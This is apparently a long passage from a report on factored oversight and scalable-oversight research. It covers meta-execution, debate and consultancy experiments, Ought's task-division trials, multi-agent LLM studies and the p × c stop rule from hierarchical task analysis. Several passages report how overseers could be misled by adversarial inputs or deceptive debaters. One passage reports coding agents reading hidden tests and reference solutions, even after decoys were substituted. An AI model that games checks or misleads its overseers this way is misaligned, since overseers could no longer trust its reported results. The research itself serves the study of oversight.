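He tried the idea on several kinds of harmful input. Suppose a phrase makes anyone who reads it judge badly. An adversary can put the phrase into the original text, but under meta-execution no overseer reads that text in one piece. So the adversary has to make the overseers write the phrase to each other, and the overseers can make this hard by varying their wording at random.

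A misleading argument is harder to handle, because someone eventually has to evaluate it. The overseers could try to evaluate it abstractly by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], opening as little as possible. Christiano thought a wrong argument might survive even this. It might convince one overseer, then another who looked at an abstract record of the first one's reasoning, and so on at every level. He found it hard to construct an example, and wasn't sure that an argument that passed so many checks should count as harmful.

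Christiano first described this use of meta-execution in 2016 and said it was an open question whether the method could work at all. In a later note, he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but said it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. In the comments on his post, Saunders suggested that the method may also help overseers who read much more. For example, an overseer with time to read one chapter of a mathematics textbook may still not understand the concepts in a hard problem, and would have to handle them through pointers.

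### The translation example

The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that some human skills cannot be split into small steps. A translator who has seen many French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new one, but may only be able to use this knowledge by reading the sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If no overseer is allowed to read the whole sentence, none of them can use the skill.

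In the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr", "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and "mûr" can mean "ripe" or "mature". A translator sees at once that the sentence is probably about an avocado. Low-bandwidth overseers could reach the same conclusion if one of them thought to ask whether ripeness is more typical of fruit or of lawyers. That question is obvious here, but it is much less clear what an overseer should ask about tone, idiom or a faint hint of sarcasm, because translators often can't say what they are responding to.

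Christiano agreed that translation quality would fall but proposed to keep dividing. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system might contain no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He described the result as an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

His defence was that this overseer may still be able to learn. A large enough group could look things up, ask human translators, and work out a good policy for using their answers. Relying on outside sources has its own risks, but the system could weigh those risks case by case, which avoids building every human weakness into the overseer from the start. On this view, the lost skills are just an inconvenience as long as the impoverished overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies of it could in principle reason their way to anything. If it isn't universal,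 the group will get stuck however many copies it has.

Dai doubted that outside sources would solve the problem, because the system faces the same choice of step size when it consults them. Taking in a translator's knowledge in large pieces may also bring in errors and manipulation, while taking it in small pieces loses the same things the overseers lost by dividing the sentence. The overseers also need to know when to ask. People with a shallow grasp of a language often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a group of them may settle on the literal meaning and never consult anyone.

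The same difficulty may affect the skill the whole scheme depends on, dividing a request in a way that serves the person who made it. Dai argued that this takes a sense of what people usually mean and want, which nobody can fully put into words. Christiano replied that he hoped for a small core that would not work against the user and would become more competent as more copies worked together, not one that was already good at understanding people. He classed a misunderstood request as a mistake, not a betrayal. Dai wondered whether anyone would choose to use such a literal-minded system. By this point they disagreed mainly about whether such a core exists, and neither could produce one or show that there is none.

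The hospital's doctors are in the translator's position when they answer step 3 from experience. Low-bandwidth overseers would have to look up the link between age, kidneys and dose in a textbook. That might be safer than relying on one doctor's confident "yes", but only if somebody has written the link down.

### Classifying an image one pixel at a time

Christiano used image recognition, another skill that seems impossible to divide, to show that division can go further than one would expect. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge cannot see. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the dispute continues, it ends at a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed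 that an honest debater could win this game quite easily. The debate follows one branch down a tree of claims, so he inferred that amplification could work up the same tree from the pixels.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people play a version of the game in which each debater may reveal one pixel. In informal play, they found lying extremely difficult. In their example, an honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye, and the liar says that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until one conflicts with a pixel.

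Another player described a round in which the revealed pixel was less decisive. One side lied by identifying a dark grey pixel as part of the pupil, though it gave the colour correctly. The opponent responded by revealing a neighbouring pixel that was almost black. To use this evidence, the judge had to know that pupils are usually darker than the first pixel. People know this, just as they know how grass grows, so the judges in these games were not low-bandwidth overseers, even though they saw very few pixels. Under the strict scheme, overseers would also have to divide that knowledge or look it up.

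Dai's more basic objection was that the game works for cats and dogs because people can say how they differ. Most people can also tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how. An honest debater then has no chain of claims to offer, so the debate never narrows from the faces to a single pixel.

The experiments with an image classifier as the judge are more systematic, but they give the idea only limited support. With four pixels instead of six, Irving and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. But when the liar could change its claim during the debate, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time. The only baseline was pixels chosen at random, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

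*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports a rerun with a stricter comparison. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser picks an answer and the cells to support it. They first used a judge trained only on random cells. As the adviser got better at choosing cells, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images, because it picked whichever answer it could make the judge believe. Debate mostly prevented this drop, but it was at most 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's guesses over random cells. When the researchers trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would receive, debate did not do meaningfully better than a single adviser.

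The results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, are the least encouraging for Christiano's hope. A classifier that saw the whole picture was right 70.9% of the time. In the rerun with trained judges, the first debater's answer was right 46.0% of the time and the single adviser's 44.9%. The researchers did not consider this difference statistically significant.

These judges were small neural networks, so applying the results to people is an inference. Still, a small input is not necessarily safe, since four cells out of 36 were enough to mislead an untrained judge when someone chose them to do so. Small inputs are valuable in Christiano's scheme because testers can try them in advance, which nobody had done for these judges.

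### Whether such an overseer could compete

If an alignment method makes a system much weaker or more expensive, that system will probably lose out to systems trained without the method. In a 2019 exchange with Dai, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive. He would have welcomed it if it worked, but expected that filtering out strange inputs would be better protection. When Dai asked whether Christiano shared this view, Hubinger recalled that Christiano had last given the high- and low-bandwidth versions about even chances.

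In 2018 Saunders took Christiano to favour the low-bandwidth version, and said that understanding this made him more nervous about whether the approach would work. One participant in the discussion below his post came to think that the tasks would be "absolutely tiny" and would need "insane amounts of structure", some of it close to incomprehensible to people. Another suggested a compromise in which overseers who read freely design the core and low-bandwidth overseers then use it. A harmful input could corrupt the designers and, through them, the design. That risk may be smaller because designing the core takes far fewer overseers, perhaps 10¹⁵ instead of 10²⁰, so a harmful input has fewer chances to reach one.

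The idea has since largely dropped out of discussion. One reader searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found a single passing reference in three years. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose agenda is now shaped by what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. This concerns how well one can estimate a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, compared with running it on random inputs. The work is only loosely connected to low-bandwidth oversight, but success would help with the problem Christiano's testers faced, since random inputs can easily miss a rare failure.

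Recent work on debate also gives a reason to doubt that an overseer can be made arbitrarily simple. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested language models as judges on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate outperformed a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. They did not test judges who read five words at a time, but an overseer who could be replaced by a lookup table might well fall below that level.

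## Steps as large as one person can judge, and the doubt that these suffice

A person who can read a whole document and think about it for an hour is a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between 15 minutes and a day for each step. She takes requests in ordinary language and can look at the results of anything she delegates. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders wrote that the main requirement is that she is trying to help.

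Larger steps preserve skills that very small ones lose, such as a translator's feel for a whole sentence or a doctor's experience with older patients. Saunders expected a system built from people working in larger steps to approach problems much as people do, with common sense about human motives, and to reach solutions that others can follow. It could also do without some difficult theory, since a competent person with a good summary of the facts may decide well without an explicit decision theory.

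Researchers can also test larger steps now, with volunteers working under a time limit, and the results matter for smaller steps too. If people cannot divide a problem into 15-minute pieces, they are very unlikely to manage it with five-word pieces. If they succeed, they may be able to divide the 15-minute pieces further.

Steps this large are less secure, because nobody can test in advance everything a person might read in 15 minutes. Suppose each turn has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the overseer badly misled. Ought's two-level tree, with its 10,100 copies, would then contain at least one misled overseer about 64% of the time, and she could pass the misleading argument on to others. But this risk matters only if people can divide hard problems into 15-minute pieces. Saunders suggested testing this by delegating a mathematics textbook exercise to people who don't know the subject and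 have 15 minutes each with the book.

### Ought's hypothesis and the case for supervising process

Ought set out to test whether people can solve hard intellectual problems by repeatedly dividing them into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The tasks are meant to be self-contained, so that someone can do one without knowing the larger problem. A person working on part of a physics problem, for example, need not know that it concerns physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, colleagues usually know what they are building and can notice when a part doesn't fit. In the hospital's tree, finding the price of a course of each drug is self-contained. Step 3 is less so, because nobody can say whether patients are "similar enough" without knowing what the comparison is for.

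Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives a broader reason to want such divisions. One can supervise an AI system by its outcomes, rewarding whatever scores well, or by its process, checking that each step is sensible. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. In Ought's view, supervising process avoids the two problems Christiano and colleagues raised: results that arrive too late and measures that a system can learn to game.

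Ought's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that fail a list of checks, and summarises the rest. One of the checks is whether the people studied were similar to the person asking. This is the hospital's step 3 almost word for word, and here too it is a single item with a yes-or-no answer. (Ought admitted that the procedure was far from a great one.)

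One weakness in the argument is that a model can learn to game an overseer's approval of each step. Supervising process therefore moves the danger of gaming from the final result to the steps, and reduces it only if the overseer can judge them. Ought also saw a practical threat in training a whole system on one overall score, which nearly always improves that score but soon leaves the parts without separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved to this kind of training, and Ought thought it an open question which other tasks would follow.

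### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought tested dividing up the work of solving problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One simple puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are about 190 million, so the solver needs both a mathematical idea and a working program.

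Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a shared code editor, then passed both to a new player who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm. The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, so those four successes cannot be compared with a solo success rate. The organisers estimated that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 of the 40 problems. But many chains stopped early. In a count made near the end, Ought (2018) recorded 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or about 70 minutes of work. Some of the players could not have solved these problems alone either, so it is hard to know how many failures were caused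 by dividing the work.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. On another problem, 13 attempts ended in an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain, of 41 players, had to count numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one and which contain every digit from 0 to 9. One line of the code failed to record that the first digit had been used. The mistake remained up to the last player because nobody could both understand the program and search it for errors in ten minutes.

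One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read them. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The organisers concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, though practice might change this. They didn't think they had learned much about the larger hypothesis, and they did not continue the experiment. The relay was in any case a loose test of that hypothesis, because the players worked in a chain instead of a tree and did not have to create self-contained tasks.

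Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with proper trees, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that one person answers in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two, though Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve them reliably. Ought came to prefer limiting how much people read, to perhaps 400 characters, over limiting their time, because the time limit made them frantic.

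### Dividing the evaluation instead of the work

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the organisation then moved from dividing tasks to dividing their evaluation. In the new experiments, an expert who had seen everything built the argument, and other people with little context checked its parts. This is closer to what factored oversight needs, because the people with little context no longer have to work out how to divide the problem.

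The film-review experiment was of this kind. The expert used quotations and smaller claims to support a claim about a review, and at least four people judged each step. Judges who saw the claim with no argument did no better than chance. The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones when it used two levels of argument and a scoring rule tuned afterwards to accept few false claims.

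That is a real gain in catching bad arguments, but it depends on how the judgments are scored. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that other reasonable scoring rules cut accuracy from 69% to as low as 55%. Ought also found that many steps were still hard and required fine distinctions about what a phrase implied. Some true claims failed because no short quotation could prove them. For example, a critic may show that a film is experimental by describing its scenes over two paragraphs. Ought proposed using smaller steps in larger trees, but had not yet tried this.

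### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought results like the relay's were entirely predictable. He called his argument a rant and said it reflected his intuitions, not his considered view. A participant had told him that the relay's notes were mostly useless, and that problems were solved when one person ignored the notes and did all the work in a single turn. Prize Strings is a counterexample to this, though a short one.

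Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary working life. When a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract, neither of them knows both the law and what the business needs from the contract. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would end up with a better contract than the two produce together. He had seen the same thing with product designers who can write code. For centuries, firms have had good financial reasons to solve this problem, but he knows of no general solution.

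An engineer who agreed with him described design teams in which everybody had to keep explaining their work to everybody else. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, or the best solution to a chip problem was to notice that the customer needed something else. Ten people could find such solutions, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not, because nobody would know enough to see the connections.

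Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he denies that people can divide problems in general. A safety scheme built on division has to divide every subproblem it meets, and he thinks it will fail if people cannot divide even one of them without missing something crucial. If people could divide 999 of every 1,000 subproblems, a project with 5,000 of them would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding a failure.

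That calculation is too strict because it assumes that every failure ruins the answer. If the hospital committee couldn't divide the question of the changeover cost in step 9, it could guess the figure to within a factor of two and reach the same decision. The objection has force when a question that can't be divided also decides the answer, as step 3 does.

### Replies from defenders of large trees

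Wei Dai, though sceptical of such trees himself, questioned whether lessons from companies apply to them. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' differing interests, which lead them to hide information and claim credit. Copies of one helpful person would have no such motive, and they would supply almost unlimited free labour.

Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still struggle to find out what matters to each other. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly not out for themselves but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the discussion said that early in the Covid pandemic, his housemates trusted each other completely and still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They stopped negotiating when they set a price of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection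 that a person brought home. With the price, they could tell how much a walk with a friend was worth to somebody else, which they had not learned just by being honest with each other.

Wentworth also feared that a tree of well-meaning people would spread bad ideas. Someone far down might ignore the question she was given and send up an urgent message for the person at the top. If the message is striking enough, each level passes it on, and in a huge tree the messages that reach the top will be the ones people are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true.

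The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a different defence. He didn't count the relay's result against larger trees because, before anyone had played, he had thought it plausible that the fifth player, say, would solve a 45-minute problem by ignoring the notes and reading it afresh. He also argued that because one model would fill every position, its designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said someone should test it on people now.

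Shah also argues from size. If each overseer can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, overseers. Eight billion people taking 15-minute turns without a break would need more than four quadrillion years to fill it. A tree that large might try a vast number of approaches, so the failure of a hundred volunteers at a puzzle is weak evidence about it. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it also removes the main way to test whether the idea works. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost anything by supposing that the trend reverses at some size nobody has tried.

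Both sides are more hopeful about mathematics. A proved lemma is true regardless of how it is used, so people can use it without knowing how its author found it. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world.

### Solving a subproblem and making progress

The writer Rafael Harth asked what separates solving a subproblem from merely making progress, a question that helps explain this difference. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has learned something, and one could call whatever she learned the solution to a subproblem.

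His answer is the length of the solution, and by "solution" he means all the information about the subproblem that matters for the whole problem. A chess player who studies a position for an hour ends up with dozens of half-connected ideas that she could not summarise briefly. But if she asks only whether moving the bishop to a certain square is good, and finds that it loses in four moves, the whole solution is that the move is terrible, and she can forget everything she calculated to find that out.

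Large software projects depend on the same thing. Harth imagined a 900,000-line program divided among three teams. If each team needs only a short description of how the other two parts behave, its job is hardly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program, but the division saves very little if each team has to understand the other parts in detail. Most relay players handed on their progress, but the request for a fast test for primes was a subproblem in Harth's sense, because the next player needed only the finished test.

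A short answer can leave out part of the solution, though. The solution to the hospital's step 8 is €30,000, and nobody needs to know more. The answer to step 3 is even shorter, a single "yes", but the committee may also need to know that the doctor was relying on how the drug acts on the heart and gave little thought to the kidneys. By Harth's definition those reasons are part of the solution, so a tree that passes up only the "yes" leaves some of it out.

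Harth also distinguished what debate and HCH require. An idealised debate requires only that every question have some tree that supports the right answer and ends in statements the judge can verify, because a capable debater will find it. In HCH, the people in the tree have to find the divisions themselves. Harth was cautiously optimistic about debate but doubted that HCH would be much more capable than people, since people improve their ways of dividing a subject slowly, as they learn it. Wentworth's objection therefore applies more strongly to HCH, though he was equally critical of debate, which he compared to a jury trial too long for any juror to follow.

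### Tests with language models

Researchers can now fill a tree with language models instead of scarce volunteers. The results largely fit Harth's account. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The team assigned one move to each model call, and the system completed them all without a mistake.

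For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. This works because the next call needs only the position of the disks, and because the right move is the most likely answer. The team took the division into moves as given and left open how a system might find one. Voting would not help with the hospital's step 3, because if eight doctors in ten say "yes", a lead of three votes produces "yes" about 98% of the time, whether or not "yes" is right.

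Overlapping work is much harder to share. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but most required changes to the same code, and each agent saw only its own instructions. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Agents could message each other, but their messages were often vague or late, and agents also failed to stick to the changes they had agreed to make. Because the designers chose features that would overlap in the code, the results show how much an awkward division of work can hurt performance, and probably overstate the harm from a good division.

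In a more recent experiment, success depended on the size of the step itself. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, had teams of agents write a program that computes invoices in eight steps. Teams of two agents (four steps each) and four agents (two steps each) passed the tests in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed in all ten runs.

Every failure came from rounding. The tax agent had instructions to pass on unrounded figures, and the invoice agent had instructions to round once at the end. The teams discussed rounding in all ten runs and never agreed. Three taxes of €0.334 add up to €0.99 if the program rounds each one first, but to €1.00 if it rounds only the total. On a longer chain, 16 agents with one step each passed all 20 runs, so small steps do not always cause failures. The outcome depended on whether responsibility for a decision was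 split between two agents.

Models can also learn to divide tasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained to delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves. On a set of synthetic crafting tasks, with little room for text, they succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 24% for a single agent. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) cites a smaller gain for GPT-5 on questions about very long texts, from 44.0% to 56.5%, when the model could call itself on parts of the text. However, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models are generally weak at dividing a long text among helpers because ordinary training doesn't teach it, and that they had to be trained to use a strategy.

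*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) seems to contradict Wentworth by proving that every computable problem can be divided recursively. If a model can hold an amount of text S(n) at once for a problem of size n, then by calling itself it can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S(n))) steps of computation. Adding to the text it can hold therefore multiplies the number of steps it can handle, whereas a model that keeps all its reasoning in a single text would need that text to be exponentially longer. Ought had seen something similar in practice in 2018, when two worked examples were enough to teach a question-answering program to evaluate every expression in a minimal programming language.

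The proof applies only to problems for which a procedure exists. It guarantees that a machine can process each piece, but not that a person could judge whether the piece is correct. Wentworth's doubt was about problems for which nobody has a procedure, such as deciding whether a trial's patients are similar enough to a hospital's own.

### Whether the trusted step grows with the model

In iterated amplification, the atomic step is meant to grow with each round. The invoice experiment gives some support for larger steps, since agents did better with two or four steps than with one. This may not mean that overseers can accept longer steps as models complete longer tasks alone.

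A model's capability is often measured by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A 50% success rate is too low for an atomic step. Meyerson and colleagues note that success often falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If a model completes eight-hour tasks half the time and is equally likely to fail in any minute, it will reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% at about 14 minutes. In both cases, the reliable step is nearly 70 times shorter than the task the model completes half the time.

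Even a model that always finished its task might do so in a way its overseer couldn't check. Destefanis and Aste graded their teams with hidden tests and didn't tell the agents to look for them. In the main runs, agents could access the tests and opened them, along with the reference solution. The researchers then replaced these files with decoys and repeated the key conditions 244 times. In about four-fifths of these runs, agents still looked for the files. An overseer can't tell from a grade of "passed" whether an agent solved the problem or read the answers, so the perfect score on the 16-step chain is weaker evidence than it seems.

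An overseer can check only the steps she can follow in the time she has, and that limit does not rise when the model improves. If a model wrote the hospital's whole recommendation in one go, the committee could confirm the number of deaths and the price of each drug in a few minutes, but would still have to ask the model about step 3 to learn whether it had considered the patients' kidneys.

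## Steps sized by the probability and cost of failure

A committee with limited time could divide each step only as far as the damage from a mistake would justify. It would then carefully divide the question about kidneys but barely divide the one about the price of a course of drug B. Analysts of industrial work have sized steps this way since the 1960s. They were training people to run steel and petrochemical plants, so applying their rule to checking arguments is an inference.

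### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis in 1967. Earlier analysts had studied workers' movements, which are little help in understanding a job that involves watching dials and deciding when to intervene. Annett and Duncan started with goals instead, because people doing complex work may reach the same goal by different actions on different days.

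The basic unit in Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) is the operation, which has a goal (the state the person wants to reach), an input (the situation that makes the goal active), an action, and feedback (whatever indicates success). When someone hammers a nail, the goal is a nail flush with the wood, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow of the hammer, and the feedback is how the nail looks afterwards.

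An analyst can divide an operation into smaller ones, each with the same four parts. The smaller operations must not overlap, and together they must cover everything in the larger one. A plan gives their order, which may be a fixed sequence, contain a choice between two courses, or require the person to do two things at once. Unlike GOMS, the method has no standard list of smallest acts, so the analyst has to decide when to stop dividing.

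In the hospital's tree, a sensible plan would begin with step 2, the design of the trial. If the trial was badly designed, the committee can stop there. Otherwise it works through the remaining questions in any order and finishes with step 10.

Written as an operation, step 3 has a goal, an input and an action, but no feedback. The goal is to know whether the trial's result applies to the hospital's patients, the input is a sound trial, and the action is to compare two tables. After the doctor writes "yes", she will not learn whether she was right until the hospital has used the drug for a year or more, if ever. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback. In one of his examples, a plant operator lowers the temperature of a vessel and sees the effect on the chemicals only in a later laboratory test.

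### The p × c criterion

Annett and Duncan's stop rule is the p × c criterion. For each operation, the analyst estimates the probability p that someone will fail at it and the cost c of that failure, and multiplies the two. The analyst divides the operation further unless the product is acceptably low.

This saves work. Armed forces and other large organisations often fix the number of levels in advance, such as job, task and subtask, which gives some parts of the work more detail than anyone needs and others too little. Annett reproduces a much less even analysis of supermarket checkout work. The analyst identified five main operations and did not break down four of them, including setting up the till and cleaning the conveyor belt. The fifth, dealing with customers' purchases, is broken down into up to three more levels, with notes on where staff need more training, such as spotting forged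 banknotes.

The criterion also focuses the analysis on the parts that matter most. Annett traces this idea to Alphonse Chapanis, who pointed out in 1951 that large errors contribute disproportionately to a system's total error. If the parts' errors are unrelated, the square of the system's typical error is the sum of the squares of the parts' typical errors. Suppose three parts have typical errors of 10, 3 and 3 units. The system's typical error is then √(100 + 9 + 9), or about 10.9. Halving the largest error reduces this to about 6.6, while eliminating both small ones reduces it only to 10.

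The right step size also depends on who does the work. Annett notes that a training course for complete beginners may require far more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. Beginners fail more often, so p in the criterion is higher and the task has to be divided into smaller steps.

### One tree with very unequal steps

To use the criterion, the hospital's committee has to put deaths and money on one scale. Suppose it counts each death as a loss of €1 million, looks at the first year only, and leaves a step whole if p × c is at most €20,000. With some plausible guesses for p, four of the steps come out as follows:

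| Step | Possible failure | p | c | p × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: deaths in the trial | Someone swaps the two figures | 0.001 | €18 million | €18,000 |
| Step 3: similar patients | The doctor wrongly answers "no" | 0.2 | €18 million | €3.6 million |
| Step 6: price of a course | The price is wrong by €50 | 0.02 | €30,000 | €600 |
| Step 9: changeover cost | The estimate is wrong by €20,000 | 0.5 | €20,000 | €10,000 |

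A failure in step 1 or step 3 would leave the hospital with drug A, and 18 patients would die whom drug B would have saved. The figure of 0.2 applies if eight doctors in ten answer "yes" to step 3 and "yes" is right. If "no" is right, eight in ten are wrong, and the hospital would instead pay €30,000 a year more for a drug that may not help and may harm patients whose kidneys can't clear it.

Only step 3 fails, by a factor of 180, so the committee should divide it and leave step 9 whole, even though step 9 takes far longer.

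The committee could divide step 3 into the questions a careful beginner would ask about kidneys, and also ask whether the benefit is as large at 74 as at 61. Someone can count from the hospital's records how many patients have weak kidneys, so that question needs no further division. The question of how much of the drug would build up in those patients may need further division, or a measurement. But if a kidney specialist were wrong about such questions only once in a thousand times, p × c would be €18,000 and she could answer step 3 without dividing it.

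### A budget for the whole tree

Annett's criterion applies to one operation at a time, so an analyst who took it literally could get any task under the limit just by splitting it into smaller operations.

Suppose a task has p = 0.02 and c = 1,000, in whatever unit the analyst uses. It scores 20, so it fails a limit of 5. The analyst cuts it into ten parts with p = 0.002 each. A mistake in any part still ruins the whole task, so the cost remains 1,000. Every part now scores 2 and passes. But if the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is

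1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0198

The whole task still scores about 20, because dividing it on paper hasn't made anyone less likely to make a mistake.

The limit must therefore be a budget for the whole tree. With a budget of 5, the ten parts can score only 0.5 each on average, so a score of 2 each is too high. In the hospital's case, a limit of €20,000 per step would allow an expected loss of €200,000 in a tree of ten steps and €2 million in a tree of 100. The committee would do better to decide what loss it can accept for the whole recommendation and divide that among the steps. Adding the scores is a cautious way to check the total, because the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even when the failures are related.

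Dividing a step does help if it exposes an error or allows a remedy. Suppose the analyst looks more closely at the ten parts and finds that nine have p = 0.0001 each and the tenth has p = 0.0191. The total is still 20, but 19.1 of it comes from the tenth part. If a second person checks that part and catches four out of five mistakes, its score falls to about 3.8 and the total to about 4.7, which is within the budget.

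Once the task is divided, Annett's procedure requires the analyst to propose a remedy for each serious source of failure and, if possible, test it. The remedy might be a checklist, better equipment or more training. Annett regrets that analysts rarely, if ever, report the results of these tests, so there is little direct evidence of how well the method works.

### How the level of detail changes the probability

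Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants use human reliability analysis to estimate p for human mistakes. An analyst can assign a probability of error to each flip of a switch or to a crew's whole response to an alarm, and the choice affects the result.

Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, describe the Ispra study, a European comparison published in 1989. In its first phase, teams of analysts chose which human failures to study, and their choices differed so much that their results were hard to compare. In the second phase, all the teams analysed the same failure. Some divided it more finely and arrived at lower probabilities, which were unrealistic because the teams had not properly accounted for connections between mistakes. For the third phase, the organisers gave every team the same division into tasks.

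A case with two pharmacists illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each of them overlooks a kidney problem one time in ten, and a patient comes to harm only if both overlook it. If their mistakes are unrelated, this happens once in 100 cases. But if the second pharmacist has read a note from the first that says "no problem", she is more likely to overlook it too. THERP, an early method of human reliability analysis, includes formulas for this. When the dependence between two people is high, the probability that the second fails after the first has failed is

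(1 + p) / 2

With p = 0.1 this is 0.55, so both pharmacists overlook the problem in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. An analyst who divides the check into two steps and multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 will underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than five, though one who treats the whole check as a single step might never need this correction.

Dividing a task more finely can also raise the estimated probability of failure. THERP assigns probabilities to single steps in a procedure and has clear rules for combining them. SPAR-H, a simpler method based partly on THERP, assigns one probability to a whole event, which is usually already defined when the analyst receives it. For an action, it starts from 0.001 and multiplies by eight factors, including stress, available time and the quality of the written procedures. If an analyst divides an ordinary event into nine subtasks, gives each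 the starting value of 0.001 and adds them up, the result is about 0.009, nine times SPAR-H's estimate for the whole event.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, studied this problem with a simulation. They generated 5,000 cases of each of several subtasks, grouped the subtasks in threes, and tried four ways of combining the factors. In one of their examples, the stress factors for three subtasks are 5, 1 and 5. If all the other factors are normal, the four rules give these probabilities for the whole event:

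| Rule | Combined stress factor | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 3.67 | 0.0037 |
| Take the median | 5 | 0.005 |
| Take the largest | 5 | 0.005 |
| Multiply | 25 | 0.025 |

The highest result is nearly seven times the lowest for the same work. Treating each subtask as an independent chance to fail gives another figure, about 0.011.

In the full simulation, taking the largest factors greatly overestimated the probability of error, while taking the median came closest to the figures for the single subtasks. The assumed working conditions mattered even more than the choice of rule. When every level of each factor was equally likely, most error probabilities were close to 100%, but with frequencies drawn from a database of plant events, the vast majority were below 2.5%. Herberger and Boring concluded that SPAR-H's error probabilities become unreliable unless analysts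 carefully control the level of detail, though they saw no reason to redo existing analyses of whole events. The simulation shows that the rules give different results, but it can't establish which rule is right because no real operators took part.

In factored oversight, a limit on p × c therefore means little until someone specifies the level of detail at which to estimate p. The committee can learn little about a single step from an error rate measured on whole recommendations.

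THERP also suggests where to put the boundaries between steps. It originally defined a task as ending where its errors no longer depended on those of other tasks. Boring and Joe similarly let analysts group subtasks that belong together, as long as the grouping doesn't hide a dependence. If one doctor answers the questions about age and kidneys from the same assumption, the committee should not treat her answers as independent evidence. It could keep both questions in one step or give one to somebody else.

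### How far analysts agree on where to stop

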